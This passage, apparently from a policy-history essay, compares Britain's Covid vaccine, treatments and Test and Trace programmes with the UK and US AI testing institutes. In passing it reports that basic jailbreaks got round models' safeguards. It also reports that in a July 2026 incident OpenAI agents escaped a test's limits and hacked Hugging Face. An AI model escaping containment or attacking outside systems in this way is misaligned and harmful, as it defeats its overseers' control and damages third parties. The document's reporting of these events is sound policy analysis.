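Some of the weakness was not the treatments teams' fault. An antiviral works best very soon after infection, so the NHS had to find the right patients and get the drug to them within days. The government's decision to protect the Vaccine Taskforce's leaders from distraction may also have left fewer good people to work on treatments. If so, the vaccine programme succeeded partly by keeping people the treatments programme needed, which makes the two harder to compare.

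The Vaccine Taskforce had some responsibility for antibodies that prevent infection, but had less success with them. The best-known was Evusheld, intended for people whom vaccines protect poorly. The government never bought it. Bingham thought this morally wrong, and Dix believed the real reason was cost. The government's chief medical adviser, Chris Whitty, and one of his deputies, Jonathan Van-Tam, considered Evusheld less important once the vaccines worked, although Whitty accepted that it would have had "at least some niche use". The taskforce's reputation and contacts were not enough to get the government to buy a product it did not want.

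### NHS Test and Trace

Test and Trace resembled the Vaccine Taskforce more closely than the treatments teams did. Matt Hancock, then health secretary, announced the programme in April 2020, and it opened on 28 May. It tested people for the virus, asked infected people whom they had met, and told those contacts to stay at home. Its executive chair, Dido Harding, had run the telecoms company TalkTalk and was already chairing NHS Improvement, which oversaw English hospitals. Harding reported to the prime minister and the head of the civil service, although the service was part of the health department.

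The service had a budget of £22.2 billion for 2020–21 and spent £13.5 billion, more than four times what the Vaccine Taskforce had spent on vaccines by October 2021.

The National Audit Office's *The government's approach to test and trace in England* (2020) found that testing capacity had grown fivefold between May and October, reaching the public target of 500,000 tests a day. But that figure was a theoretical maximum, and the number laboratories processed averaged only 68% of it. The test and trace service had not planned for a surge in demand when schools and universities reopened in September. It rationed tests and told some people to travel hundreds of miles for one. By mid-October, only 14% of people tested in person in the community got their results within 24 hours, down from 93% in June.

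Contact tracing, by contrast, had too many staff at first. In May the health department hired 3,000 health professionals and 18,000 call handlers for three months, under contracts that did not allow it to reduce the number of call handlers. In mid-June the health professionals were busy for 4% of their paid time and the call handlers for 1%. Even so, between May and early November the service reached 66% of the contacts it identified, below the 80% minimum that the government's scientific advisers had set for an effective system.

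Councils already employed public health staff with experience of tracing, but the department did not examine whether it could use them for the national service. An internal review of 15 other countries found that none had used private contractors to expand tracing, and that they had generally built on their existing public health teams. Test and Trace replied that building central capacity first was the only feasible approach in the time available. In July, councils began to set up their own schemes for people the national service could not reach, and nearly all had one by the following spring.

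The National Audit Office's *Test and trace in England* (2021) shows that performance later improved. By late April 2021, 90% of people tested in person in the community had their results within 24 hours, and the service had reached at least 84% of contacts every week since early December. If judged only by such targets, the service would count as dependable after about a year and would tie with the Vaccine Taskforce at the top of the table.

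The auditors still found expensive spare capacity. Laboratories used 45% of their capacity between November and April. The service had sent out 691 million rapid home tests by late May, but people had registered results for only 96 million of them. It had also planned to reduce its use of consultants, yet employed slightly more in April than in December. Consultants made up 45% of its central staff.

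Parliament's Public Accounts Committee was harsher in its *Twenty-Third Report* (October 2021). According to a summary on Wired-Gov, it concluded that the service "has not achieved its main objective" of breaking chains of infection and helping people return to normal life. The committee called the two-year budget of £37 billion "eye watering" and noted that there had been two more national lockdowns. The £37 billion was the amount allocated, though it is often quoted as the programme's cost. The service left £8.7 billion of the first year's share unspent.

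The lockdowns are weaker evidence against the service than they look, because infections might have been higher without it. The service estimated from its own model that in October 2020 testing, tracing and isolation together cut the number of people each case infected by 18 to 33%. Most of that reduction came from people staying at home as soon as they felt ill. The auditors noted that the model assumed nobody would have done this without the service, although some would have. A separate study funded by the department estimated that the contact-tracing app prevented between 100,000 and 900,000 cases in three months. These ranges are wide enough that the programme could have been useful or rather poor.

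Its defenders can also say that much of the infrastructure did not exist in spring 2020, and that the service's laboratories helped Britain supply about 30% of the virus sequences that countries shared. Above all, the service depended on the public's cooperation. In surveys, only a minority of people with symptoms asked for a test, and only 43% of people with symptoms reported fully following the isolation rules.

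The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its report on testing and tracing on 19 November 2026. According to the summary in Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, Britain had developed a reliable test by January 2020 but had not coordinated its laboratories well enough to keep testing the public in March. The inquiry also found that people told to isolate received too little money and practical help.

### Testing the supposed causes

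The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology told the inquiry that the Vaccine Taskforce succeeded for several reasons, including outside experts, a single objective and a single accountable leader. The department was praising the work of its own predecessor, which had housed the taskforce, and its account is simpler than the record. Boris Johnson had given Bingham three aims, and the business department held Nick Elliott, not Bingham, formally responsible for performance.

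The table below takes six features that people commonly credit and looks for them in all three programmes.

| Supposed cause | Vaccine Taskforce | Treatments and antivirals | Test and Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside leader | Yes | For antivirals only | Yes |
| Access to the top | Prime minister | Through the health department | Prime minister |
| Money | Ample | No overall budget for antivirals | Ample |
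| Measurable goal | A vaccine by the end of 2020 | Two home treatments in 2021 | 500,000 tests a day, and others |
| Inherited capacity | Vaccines in development | Existing drugs and NHS hospitals | A working test and experienced local staff |
| Power over other bodies | Mainly through contracts | Little | Mainly through contracts |

Test and Trace had an outside leader, a direct line to the prime minister and more money than it could spend, so even all three together are not sufficient for success. Harding, who led it, and Bingham both came from outside government, but Bingham knew the drug industry well, while Harding had no comparable background in infectious disease. Perhaps relevant experience helps and coming from outside government does not.

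A measurable goal is not enough either, since both weaker programmes had one. Test and Trace reached its target of 500,000 tests a day on time, but many people who needed a test or a quick result could not get one. Although the target helped to get laboratories built, it did not measure what the public needed. Regulatory approval of a vaccine was a much more reliable measure of progress.

Inherited capacity helps only if the new body uses it. RECOVERY made good use of the NHS's hospitals, but Test and Trace at first left out most of the experienced local staff. Even the Vaccine Taskforce inherited uneven capacity. Alexandra Jones agreed at a UK Covid-19 Inquiry hearing that Britain had strong research before the pandemic but little vaccine manufacturing and no way to make mRNA vaccines. The Atomic Energy Commission took over Los Alamos and the Clinton Laboratories, but only Los Alamos recovered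 quickly.

None of the British Covid programmes could give orders to other departments, so they provide little evidence about whether such power matters. The Government Digital Service is a better case. It could block departments' spending, but its Verify programme still failed, so such power does not guarantee success. It is not necessary either, because OSRD produced radar without any authority over the army or navy.

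Lack of money could explain some of the trouble with antivirals. Gray had industry experience and a clear goal, but had to get the Treasury to agree to each purchase. Bingham's contracts also needed approval, but from a panel of ministers that met to consider them. The difference suggests that agreeing the budget in advance saves time, although the Treasury may also have been less willing to pay because vaccines were already working by then.

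Gross and Sampat's comparison of American innovation policy in the war and the pandemic suggests another possible cause. OSRD had essentially one user, the armed forces, which could set priorities and report problems from the field. In the pandemic, hospitals, schools, companies and households needed different things. The Vaccine Taskforce was closer to the wartime pattern, because it could do most of its work by negotiating with a few companies. Test and Trace needed millions of people to notice symptoms, get tested, name their contacts and stay at home. This explanation fits these two cases well, but Gross and Sampat wrote in June 2021, before the crisis was over and without the kind of records they had for OSRD.

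Their comparison also shows why it is risky to treat wartime and pandemic programmes as repeats of the same experiment. At its height OSRD spent about $2.5 billion a year in 2020 prices. By 2019 the federal government was spending more than $130 billion a year on research and development, through large agencies with their own procedures. Paying universities for research was radical in 1940 but ordinary by 2020, so the same policy could have had quite different effects.

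### How much so few cases can prove

Six features, each either present or absent, can combine in 2^6 = 64 ways. The seven bodies and the two weaker programmes cover at most nine of these combinations, and they also differ in country, period and task.

Chance could easily produce a convincing pattern among the successes. Suppose that 80% of all emergency programmes have a certain feature and that it makes no difference to the result. The probability that seven successful programmes all have it is 0.8^7, or about 21%. With six such features, independent of one another, the probability that all seven successes share at least one is:

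1 − (1 − 0.21)^6 ≈ 0.76, or 76%

A historian who looked only at the successes would therefore have about a three in four chance of finding a shared feature that had no effect. The 80% figure is invented, but prime ministers and presidents tend to give emergency programmes money and attention.

Comparing projects within one body helps a little, because the leader, the sponsor and often the budget stay the same. OSRD's radar reached the troops, but its new malaria drug and synthetic penicillin did not arrive in time. Gross and Sampat note, however, that historians credit the penicillin research with helping to produce new drugs in the 1950s. The Government Digital Service built both GOV.UK and the less successful Verify. The different results within each body must come mostly from the task or from how people went about it.

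One clear failure shows that a feature does not guarantee success, but the feature may still help. Test and Trace might have built its laboratories more slowly without access to the prime minister, and the Antivirals Taskforce might have bought fewer drugs if its chair had not known the industry.

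## What Britain's AI institute copied and what it left out

Britain's AI taskforce ended up doing a different job from the one the government had in mind when it first compared the body with the Vaccine Taskforce. In April 2023 the government planned to spend the first £100 million on AI infrastructure and on buying AI for public services, with pilot projects within about six months. The plan covered safety, but also economic growth and "sovereign" national capabilities. A body with that job would have had products to choose between and money to buy them, much as the Vaccine Taskforce did.

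By June the taskforce's main task was safety research ahead of an international summit that autumn, and by September it was building a research team to test frontier models. Ministers kept the comparison with vaccines even after this change. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a meeting in 2023 at which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that AI's abilities were accelerating. Since the April plan was mostly about growth, the meeting probably explains the taskforce's change of purpose better than its creation.

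### Outside leaders, quick hiring and partners

Ian Hogarth, the taskforce's chair, was a venture capitalist like Kate Bingham. He had also founded a technology company and co-written an annual report on AI since 2018. He reported jointly to the prime minister and the science secretary. According to the UK government, he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) or safety tools for them. These terms were stricter than Moncef Slaoui's at Operation Warp Speed. They also had to last longer than Bingham's, because Hogarth was still chair in late 2026.

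Hogarth praised the "General Groves" energy of Ollie Ilott, a civil servant who had run the prime minister's domestic private office and, early in the pandemic, the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team. Ilott's position was closer to Nick Elliott's at the Vaccine Taskforce than to Groves's. Groves could build factories, while Ilott mainly had to recruit people and get decisions out of other officials.

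The Frontier AI Taskforce also borrowed people, as earlier bodies had. Yarin Gal became research director but kept a post at Oxford, and the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, came on secondment. The taskforce's other partners included the security firm Trail of Bits and ARC Evals, a non-profit that had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. The director of GCHQ joined the advisory board. The team could therefore use testing methods and knowledge of security threats that others had spent years developing, although Hogarth wrote of a "standing start".

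There are reasons to be wary of the claim that the team gathered over 50 years of experience in 11 weeks. The figure adds up everyone's experience, so fifty people with one year each would count the same as five researchers with ten years each. It also doesn't show how much time people with other jobs could give to the team. The starting point was low partly because it covered only one department and left out any relevant experts at GCHQ or in Downing Street's data science team. A better early sign of skill came in May 2024, when the institute reported that its AI agents had placed it among the top three teams on GAIA, a public test of AI assistants.

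The AI Security Institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024 and more than 100 technical staff by late 2026. It puts its funding at £66 million a year, and it has priority access to public computing facilities that cost more than £1.5 billion. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office called it the best-funded institute of its kind in the world.

Rishi Sunak and Matt Clifford, who both helped set up the institute, later took roles at Anthropic, one of the companies it tests. Sunak became an adviser. In the UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, the committee that reviews former ministers' jobs noted that AI had been a significant priority for him in office. Clifford, who had advised ministers on setting up the taskforce and was vice-chair of its advisory board, took a lobbying role while remaining chair of ARIA, a public research funder. In the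 Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), its chair, Chi Onwurah, called this a "clear conflict of interest". Her complaint was about ARIA, and neither move shows that anyone influenced the institute's tests.

### From the first tests to advice ministers used

The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) states that the institute had tested a frontier model, which it does not name, before the model's release and within about a year of the founding decision of March 2023. In April 2024 the institute tested models that were already public. It looked at whether they could help with cyber attacks or with dangerous chemistry and biology, how well they could act on their own, and how easily users could get round their safeguards. Even basic "jailbreaks", prompts designed to make a model ignore its safeguards, worked.

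The institute published the main results in May. It also released Inspect, its testing software, for anyone to use free of charge. The institute had real products after 14 months, but publishing them does not by itself count as a first useful result.

There is evidence that companies had corrected faults by October 2025, 31 months after the founding decision. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes how Anthropic and OpenAI reported working with the institute and its American counterpart to test and strengthen their safeguards. The companies may well have corrected faults earlier without announcing it, so 31 months is an upper limit on the time to the first correction.

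A clearer case came in April 2026, when the institute gave a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model a simulated attack on a computer network that required 32 steps. Mythos was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. On 15 April two ministers warned business leaders that AI models were becoming able to do work that had previously needed rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*). They set out steps companies should take and, according to Wiggin's *Government publishes open letter to businesses*, cited the institute's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model. Basing the warning on Anthropic's own statements would have meant trusting a company's description of its product.

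The institute's director and chief strategy officer also advised the prime minister directly, in a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* at the end of November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute warned that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems. Burnham called for an agreement among the G20 countries in 2027. The letter probably strengthened his case more than it changed his mind, because AI was already a main theme of Britain's coming G20 presidency.

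### The Vaccine Taskforce's money and bargaining power

The institute copied the Vaccine Taskforce's staffing more closely than its powers or its purpose.

| Feature | Vaccine Taskforce | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Venture capitalist, for about six months | Venture capitalist, for more than three years |
| Money | £2.9 billion spent on vaccines by October 2021 | £66 million a year |
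| Approval of spending | A special panel of ministers for large contracts | In 2023, the same Treasury controls as its department |
| Goal | Secure a vaccine that works | "Minimise surprise" from advances in AI |
| What it could offer companies | Large orders, advance payments and help with trials | Expert testing and advice |

In June 2023 ministers promised the AI taskforce delegated authority, but by September it described itself as a start-up that "plays by the same rules as the rest of government". The most senior official in its department was responsible for its money, and the ordinary rules on conflicts of interest and jobs taken after leaving applied.

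This may have mattered less than it sounds, because the Vaccine Taskforce's special panel dealt with contracts worth hundreds of millions of pounds, whereas the AI team mostly needed money for salaries and computing time. But Hogarth hinted at some frustration in 2024, when he left readers to "speculate on the difficulties and bureaucracy" the team had overcome.

The difference in goals is harder to remove. Trials can show whether a vaccine works, but nobody can count the surprises that an institute has prevented. In February 2025 the science secretary explained in *Letter AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025) that the change of name from "Safety" to "Security" reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A narrower job makes success easier to judge and gives the institute users who are easier to identify, such as officials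 responsible for cyber defence.

The Vaccine Taskforce could also pay companies for what it wanted. The AI institute asks AI companies for access to their most valuable products, often before release, and has no large order to offer in return. In 2023 the companies promised the AI taskforce that preceded the institute "early or priority access" for research and safety work, but the government did not make this a legal duty. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023) stated that the institute was not a regulator, would rely on companies to share information voluntarily, and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model.

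The institute does have something to offer companies in return for access. Its department argued that only governments could run some national security tests, because these require very sensitive knowledge. In *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, Coleman and Lawrence, who support a more ambitious British policy, credit the institute's technical expertise for its early access to Mythos. Finding faults this way may cost a company less than waiting for criminals to find them. But if the company decides that the help is not worth the delay or the loss of secrecy, the institute can do little about it.

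In October 2026 the AI minister, Narayan, compared the institute's scientists with Bletchley Park's codebreakers in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). The comparison fits the recruitment of brilliant outsiders but not the institute's powers, because Bletchley could read the German navy's messages without its consent. Narayan also described Britain's first factory inspectors, appointed in 1833 because earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little without officials to enforce them. There were only four inspectors for thousands of mills, but the law let them enter a mill without the owner's consent, which is the kind of power the institute lacks.

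The AI Security Institute doesn't need permission to test open-weight models, which anyone can download. It compared models' cyber abilities and found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, an institute that lost access to every closed model could still study similar cyber abilities, but several months late. Its findings would then be of little use for warning companies before attackers got hold of a new model.

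### Access that others can withdraw

In June 2026 the American government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew the models from all users, and British access stopped for three weeks. Coleman and Lawrence report that the controls cut off the AI Security Institute too. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, objected in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) that the controls kept allied governments from using the models just when they needed them for cyber defence. Britain could not have prevented this by staying on good terms with Anthropic, because the American government made the decision.

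In the September dispute, by contrast, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving the institute access, although it did give access to comparable American organisations, the Financial Times reported. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a company had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic did not explain why. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes British fears that only Washington would get to review frontier models.

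Critics disagreed about what had gone wrong. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute relying on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute blamed American policy, arguing that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so any British strategy that relied on the institute beyond the next two years was "unserious". Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and pointed out that the British institute had more overall capacity than its American counterpart.

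The government replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). On 25 September, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reported that both companies might keep new models from the institute. This would be Anthropic's second refusal in a month, which would make it harder to see the first as an exception. In November the institute still listed access to models before release among its resources.

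Compulsory testing would be more effective against the companies' refusals than against Washington's controls. Parliament could forbid a company to sell an untested model in Britain, but it could not make the American government allow its export. A company might also release its models later in Britain, or not at all. In October 2025, when a member of the House of Lords asked about giving the institute binding regulatory functions, the government answered that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). By September 2026 Onwurah was asking whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Her letter followed a July incident in which OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In the October speech, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary",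 which left open whether testing would become compulsory.

Britain has meanwhile accepted more help from the same companies. In October 2026 HM Treasury announced £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab as part of a package meant to reduce dependence on other countries. OpenAI and Anthropic will support the lab with up to £200 million of credits for using their models, twice the public money. The credits could be very useful to the lab's scientists, but they are also one more form of support that the companies could withdraw.

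The access disputes make it hard to say when the institute began to perform dependably. If its main job is to test each leading model before release, it seems to have been doing so fairly regularly by spring 2026, about three years after the decision to found it. That would be about as long as OSRD's radar programme and the Atomic Energy Commission took. Since September it has had the skill to run the tests but no assurance of getting the models.

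### Another taskforce on the vaccine model

In July 2026 Burnham, who had just become prime minister, disbanded the science department that had housed the institute. He put the institute and the new AI Taskforce in the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. Patrick Vallance chairs the taskforce and reports to the prime minister, but the taskforce itself reports to Narayan and the head of the civil service. The UK government concluded from the Vaccine Taskforce that "an empowered unit, with clear accountability to the Prime Minister" can achieve extraordinary results. Vallance had pressed for the Vaccine Taskforce's creation and Bingham led it, although the government described Vallance as best known for leading it.

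The taskforce took people from the institute. Ilott became the taskforce's director general in August (Civil Service World, *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce*, 2026). In September Jade Leung, who had been the institute's chief technology officer, became its vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). This should help the taskforce use what the institute learns. But being close to the prime minister did not immediately make the institute easier for Parliament to reach. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that its request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, a period that included the reorganisation.

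Coleman and Lawrence think the vaccine model could suit the new taskforce if the government copied more of it. They attribute the vaccine effort's success to measurable aims, wide powers, a protected budget with quick approval from ministers, and a willingness to take risks. They therefore argue that Burnham's taskforce should have a single mission, to secure guaranteed long-term access to advanced AI by the end of this parliament, and the power to direct other departments that hold up the work.

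The budget and the measurable aim are fair lessons from the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020. The argument about powers is weaker, because that taskforce could not direct other departments. If the AI Taskforce needs that power, its job differs from that of the taskforce it is meant to copy.

There are also doubts about taskforces in general. Keenan's *A collaborative taskforce can help a government deliver its priorities*, which discusses three others that Burnham launched in September, points out that the name carries no formal powers. Badly designed taskforces duplicate or brush aside work that officials are already doing. But Keenan thinks taskforces can help with problems that cross departmental boundaries if they have a powerful sponsor and a small core team. The AI Taskforce has such a sponsor. Before Burnham took office, Manthorpe's *Andy Burnham’s AI Question* reported that AI was not in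 itself a priority for him. He has since given the AI minister a seat at the cabinet table, but AI still competes with other priorities in a way that vaccines did not in 2020.

The taskforce's official job includes spreading AI across public services. This is more like the Government Digital Service's (GDS) work than buying vaccines, because other departments own the services and have to keep running them afterwards. GDS found it hard to change how departments worked, even though it could block their spending. AI adoption also has no clear end date, so the taskforce could report many pilot projects without showing that services had improved.

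Securing access to AI models, as Coleman and Lawrence propose, would be closer to the Vaccine Taskforce's job, since it involves negotiating with a few companies. They suggest offering American companies good terms for building data centres in Britain in return for guaranteed access. This would give Britain something to bargain with, and it would give the companies a reason to lobby Washington if it restricted exports again. But Britain's offer is not very attractive yet. Coleman and Lawrence cite an estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre is worth 19% less in Britain than in America, mostly because connecting it to the grid takes ten months longer. To improve the offer, the taskforce would first need help from the departments responsible for energy and planning.

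## What the American and other AI institutes had and lacked

Vice-President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, the day Britain opened its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Britain had given its taskforce £100 million and a chair who reported to the prime minister. The American institute began as a small office inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. Congress at first gave it no dedicated funding.

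### A small office in a standards agency

NIST was a sensible home for the institute in one respect, because it had long worked with companies on voluntary standards and was not a regulator. AI developers therefore had less reason to fear it. But NIST had no experience testing frontier models for dangerous abilities, so the institute had to recruit people who had it.

In March 2024 Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on the institute. A federal fund for modernising technology lent another $10 million over the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years. Elizabeth Kelly, an economic adviser to President Biden, became director, and Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on making models behave as intended, became head of AI safety. By early 2025 the institute had more than two dozen staff in Washington and San Francisco.

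Much of the outside help came from a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations, which NIST launched in February 2024. Members joined working groups on subjects such as testing methods. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. Later that year the institute published the results of tests it had run jointly with Britain's institute on a model from each company.

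By October 2025, both companies had reported fixing weaknesses with help from the two institutes. The American institute therefore produced its first useful result within 23 months of the decision to found it.

By then it had already come close to losing much of its staff. In February 2025, as the new Trump administration was cutting the federal workforce, Fortune (2025) described fears of layoffs at the institute. Kelly had just announced that she was leaving, and NIST also had no permanent director. Kelly wrote that no other group in the government could match the institute's technical skill. She was praising her own team, but few other federal offices had tested unreleased models.

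### Three names in three years

In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre's work changed less than this suggests. It stayed inside NIST as industry's main contact for testing (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*), though it paid more attention to national security and foreign models.

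By late October 2026 the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it leads unclassified tests of whether models could help with cyber attacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It also looks for hidden backdoors in models from rival countries. Its job also includes guarding against foreign regulation that would burden American technology.

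The centre is thus supposed both to examine American AI companies' products and to help the companies abroad. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict between promoting nuclear power and regulating it. The centre's conflict is milder because the centre doesn't license anything, but it could still make unwelcome findings harder to publish. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that some members of Congress have considered moving the centre to another department, partly because the Commerce Department's main job is to promote economic growth.

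The centre also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Chris Fall took over but resigned in July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would run the centre temporarily. The centre still had no permanent head in November.

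The testing continued through these changes. In May 2026 the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI remained in force in renegotiated form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models. Companies often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers could see what the underlying model could do. Experts from other agencies could take part and comment on the results.

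Judging by the number of tests, the centre seems to have become dependable by May 2026, 30 months after the founding decision. It is harder to tell how good the tests were or who used them. In June the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, and a Republican senator wrote to two White House officials about the reports (Budd, 2026). The centre's website has an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released that month, so the ban either came slightly later or did not cover every model.

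Transformer compares the American centre unfavourably with its British counterpart, noting that the companies' safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that the American centre found. But companies choose what to include in these documents, and the centre may have passed some findings only to other agencies.

### Who decides whether a model is ready

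The centre had little influence over the most important American decisions about AI models in 2026. It appears to have tested Anthropic's new models days before the government's export controls took them offline on 12 June, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the models could do. But according to Transformer, the decision to impose the controls came out of a struggle for influence among senior officials, presidential advisers and business leaders. The centre also had only a marginal role when the government delayed the full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

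President Trump had set up a more formal process on 2 June in an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to certain powerful models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government systems, decides which models are powerful enough to qualify. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency design the framework. The commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, is only one of the officials they must consult.

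Relying on the NSA had practical advantages. It already had many computer security experts, and a detailed test of a model's hacking ability may reveal attack methods that the government wants to keep secret. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, without an outside check. It proposes using research centres that work under contract for the Defense Department, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. However, adding them would take time, and the government has at most 30 days.

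The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but kept it secret. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary only in name, because OpenAI had just seen what the government did to Anthropic. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request in June, and Axios reported in July that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center opposes the administration on many issues, but these events support its description. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) notes that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

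The American government therefore had more power over companies than the British government did, but the centre set up to test frontier models did not control that power. Transformer reports that the centre was going to play a "crucial" part in the new voluntary standards. The White House asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of the president's offices, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Some critics feared that this would let the White House alter or hide findings that industry disliked. Others thought it might bring the centre more money and influence. The US Digital Service's history partly supports both views, since White House backing helped the service get into agencies but also let a new president change its mission.

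### Compared with the American precedents

The centre had several of the features that earlier American bodies used to build expertise quickly, but mostly in a weak form.

| Feature | Main precedent | The AI centre by late 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding law | NASA | Lacked | The Commerce Department created and renamed it without a statute |
| Substantial budget | NASA | Weak | About $10 million a year from Congress |
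| Laboratories | Atomic Energy Commission | Weak | NIST had six laboratories, but companies owned the frontier models |
| Large research contracts | OSRD | Lacked | It relied on voluntary agreements and a consortium |
| Special hiring terms | US Digital Service | Weak | It could pay some senior specialists above the usual limit |

NASA's founding act gave it duties and powers that a president could not simply cancel. Congress has tried to do something similar for the AI centre. In June 2026 the House science committee approved a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would also raise the centre's funding to $20 million, the most that House rules allowed, and order a study of whether it should leave NIST. A law would make the centre harder to abolish and might help it recruit, but nobody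 would have to follow its advice unless Congress required it.

Estimates of the centre's budget differ because some include the loan. Congress provided $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, or $15 million with that year's share of the loan. ABC News puts the British institute's budget at about eight times the smaller figure, and Transformer puts it at almost six times the larger one. Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff as the American centre. The Institute for Progress estimates that the centre would need $26 million a year to do a limited version of its job and $84 million to do everything in the administration's plans for it. The think tank favours a larger centre, but it based its estimates on detailed staffing plans and conversations with other testing organisations.

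The administration accepted part of this argument. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in January 2026 that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows a request to increase the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 fiscal year. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory funding by about 14%, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, which could weaken the laboratories around the centre.

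NIST's scientists know how to make measurements reliable, which is useful for designing tests. But unlike the Atomic Energy Commission, which inherited people who had already built bombs, the centre depends on companies for the most advanced models and much of the knowledge about them. If a company withdrew from its agreement, the centre could lose access to the models it needed to study.

At its height, OSRD spent more than 200 times as much a year, adjusted for inflation, as Congress gives the AI centre. OSRD paid universities and companies for research, and the centre also works with outsiders. *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (Alder, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the company Scale AI had produced a test to help agencies judge the chemical risks of AI models. Meta, which develops its own models, had bought a large stake in Scale AI in 2025, so the centre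 needs enough expertise of its own to check its partners' tests.

The centre had more freedom in hiring than an ordinary federal office, but less than it needed. The Institute for Progress assumed a salary of $195,200 for a typical member of technical staff, which was the top of the normal federal scale in Washington. It expected senior researchers to cost more, and NIST can legally pay them above that limit. Christiano's appointment shows that the centre could attract leading experts despite its small budget. Burns was director for only four days, which may have made others less willing to leave jobs at AI companies, especially Anthropic.

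### The Genesis Mission and the Manhattan Project

American officials have used the historical precedents most openly in the Energy Department's Genesis Mission. Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. In the order, he called the race to lead in AI "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", according to Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data*. Energy Secretary Chris Wright added a comparison with the Apollo programme in the department's announcement.

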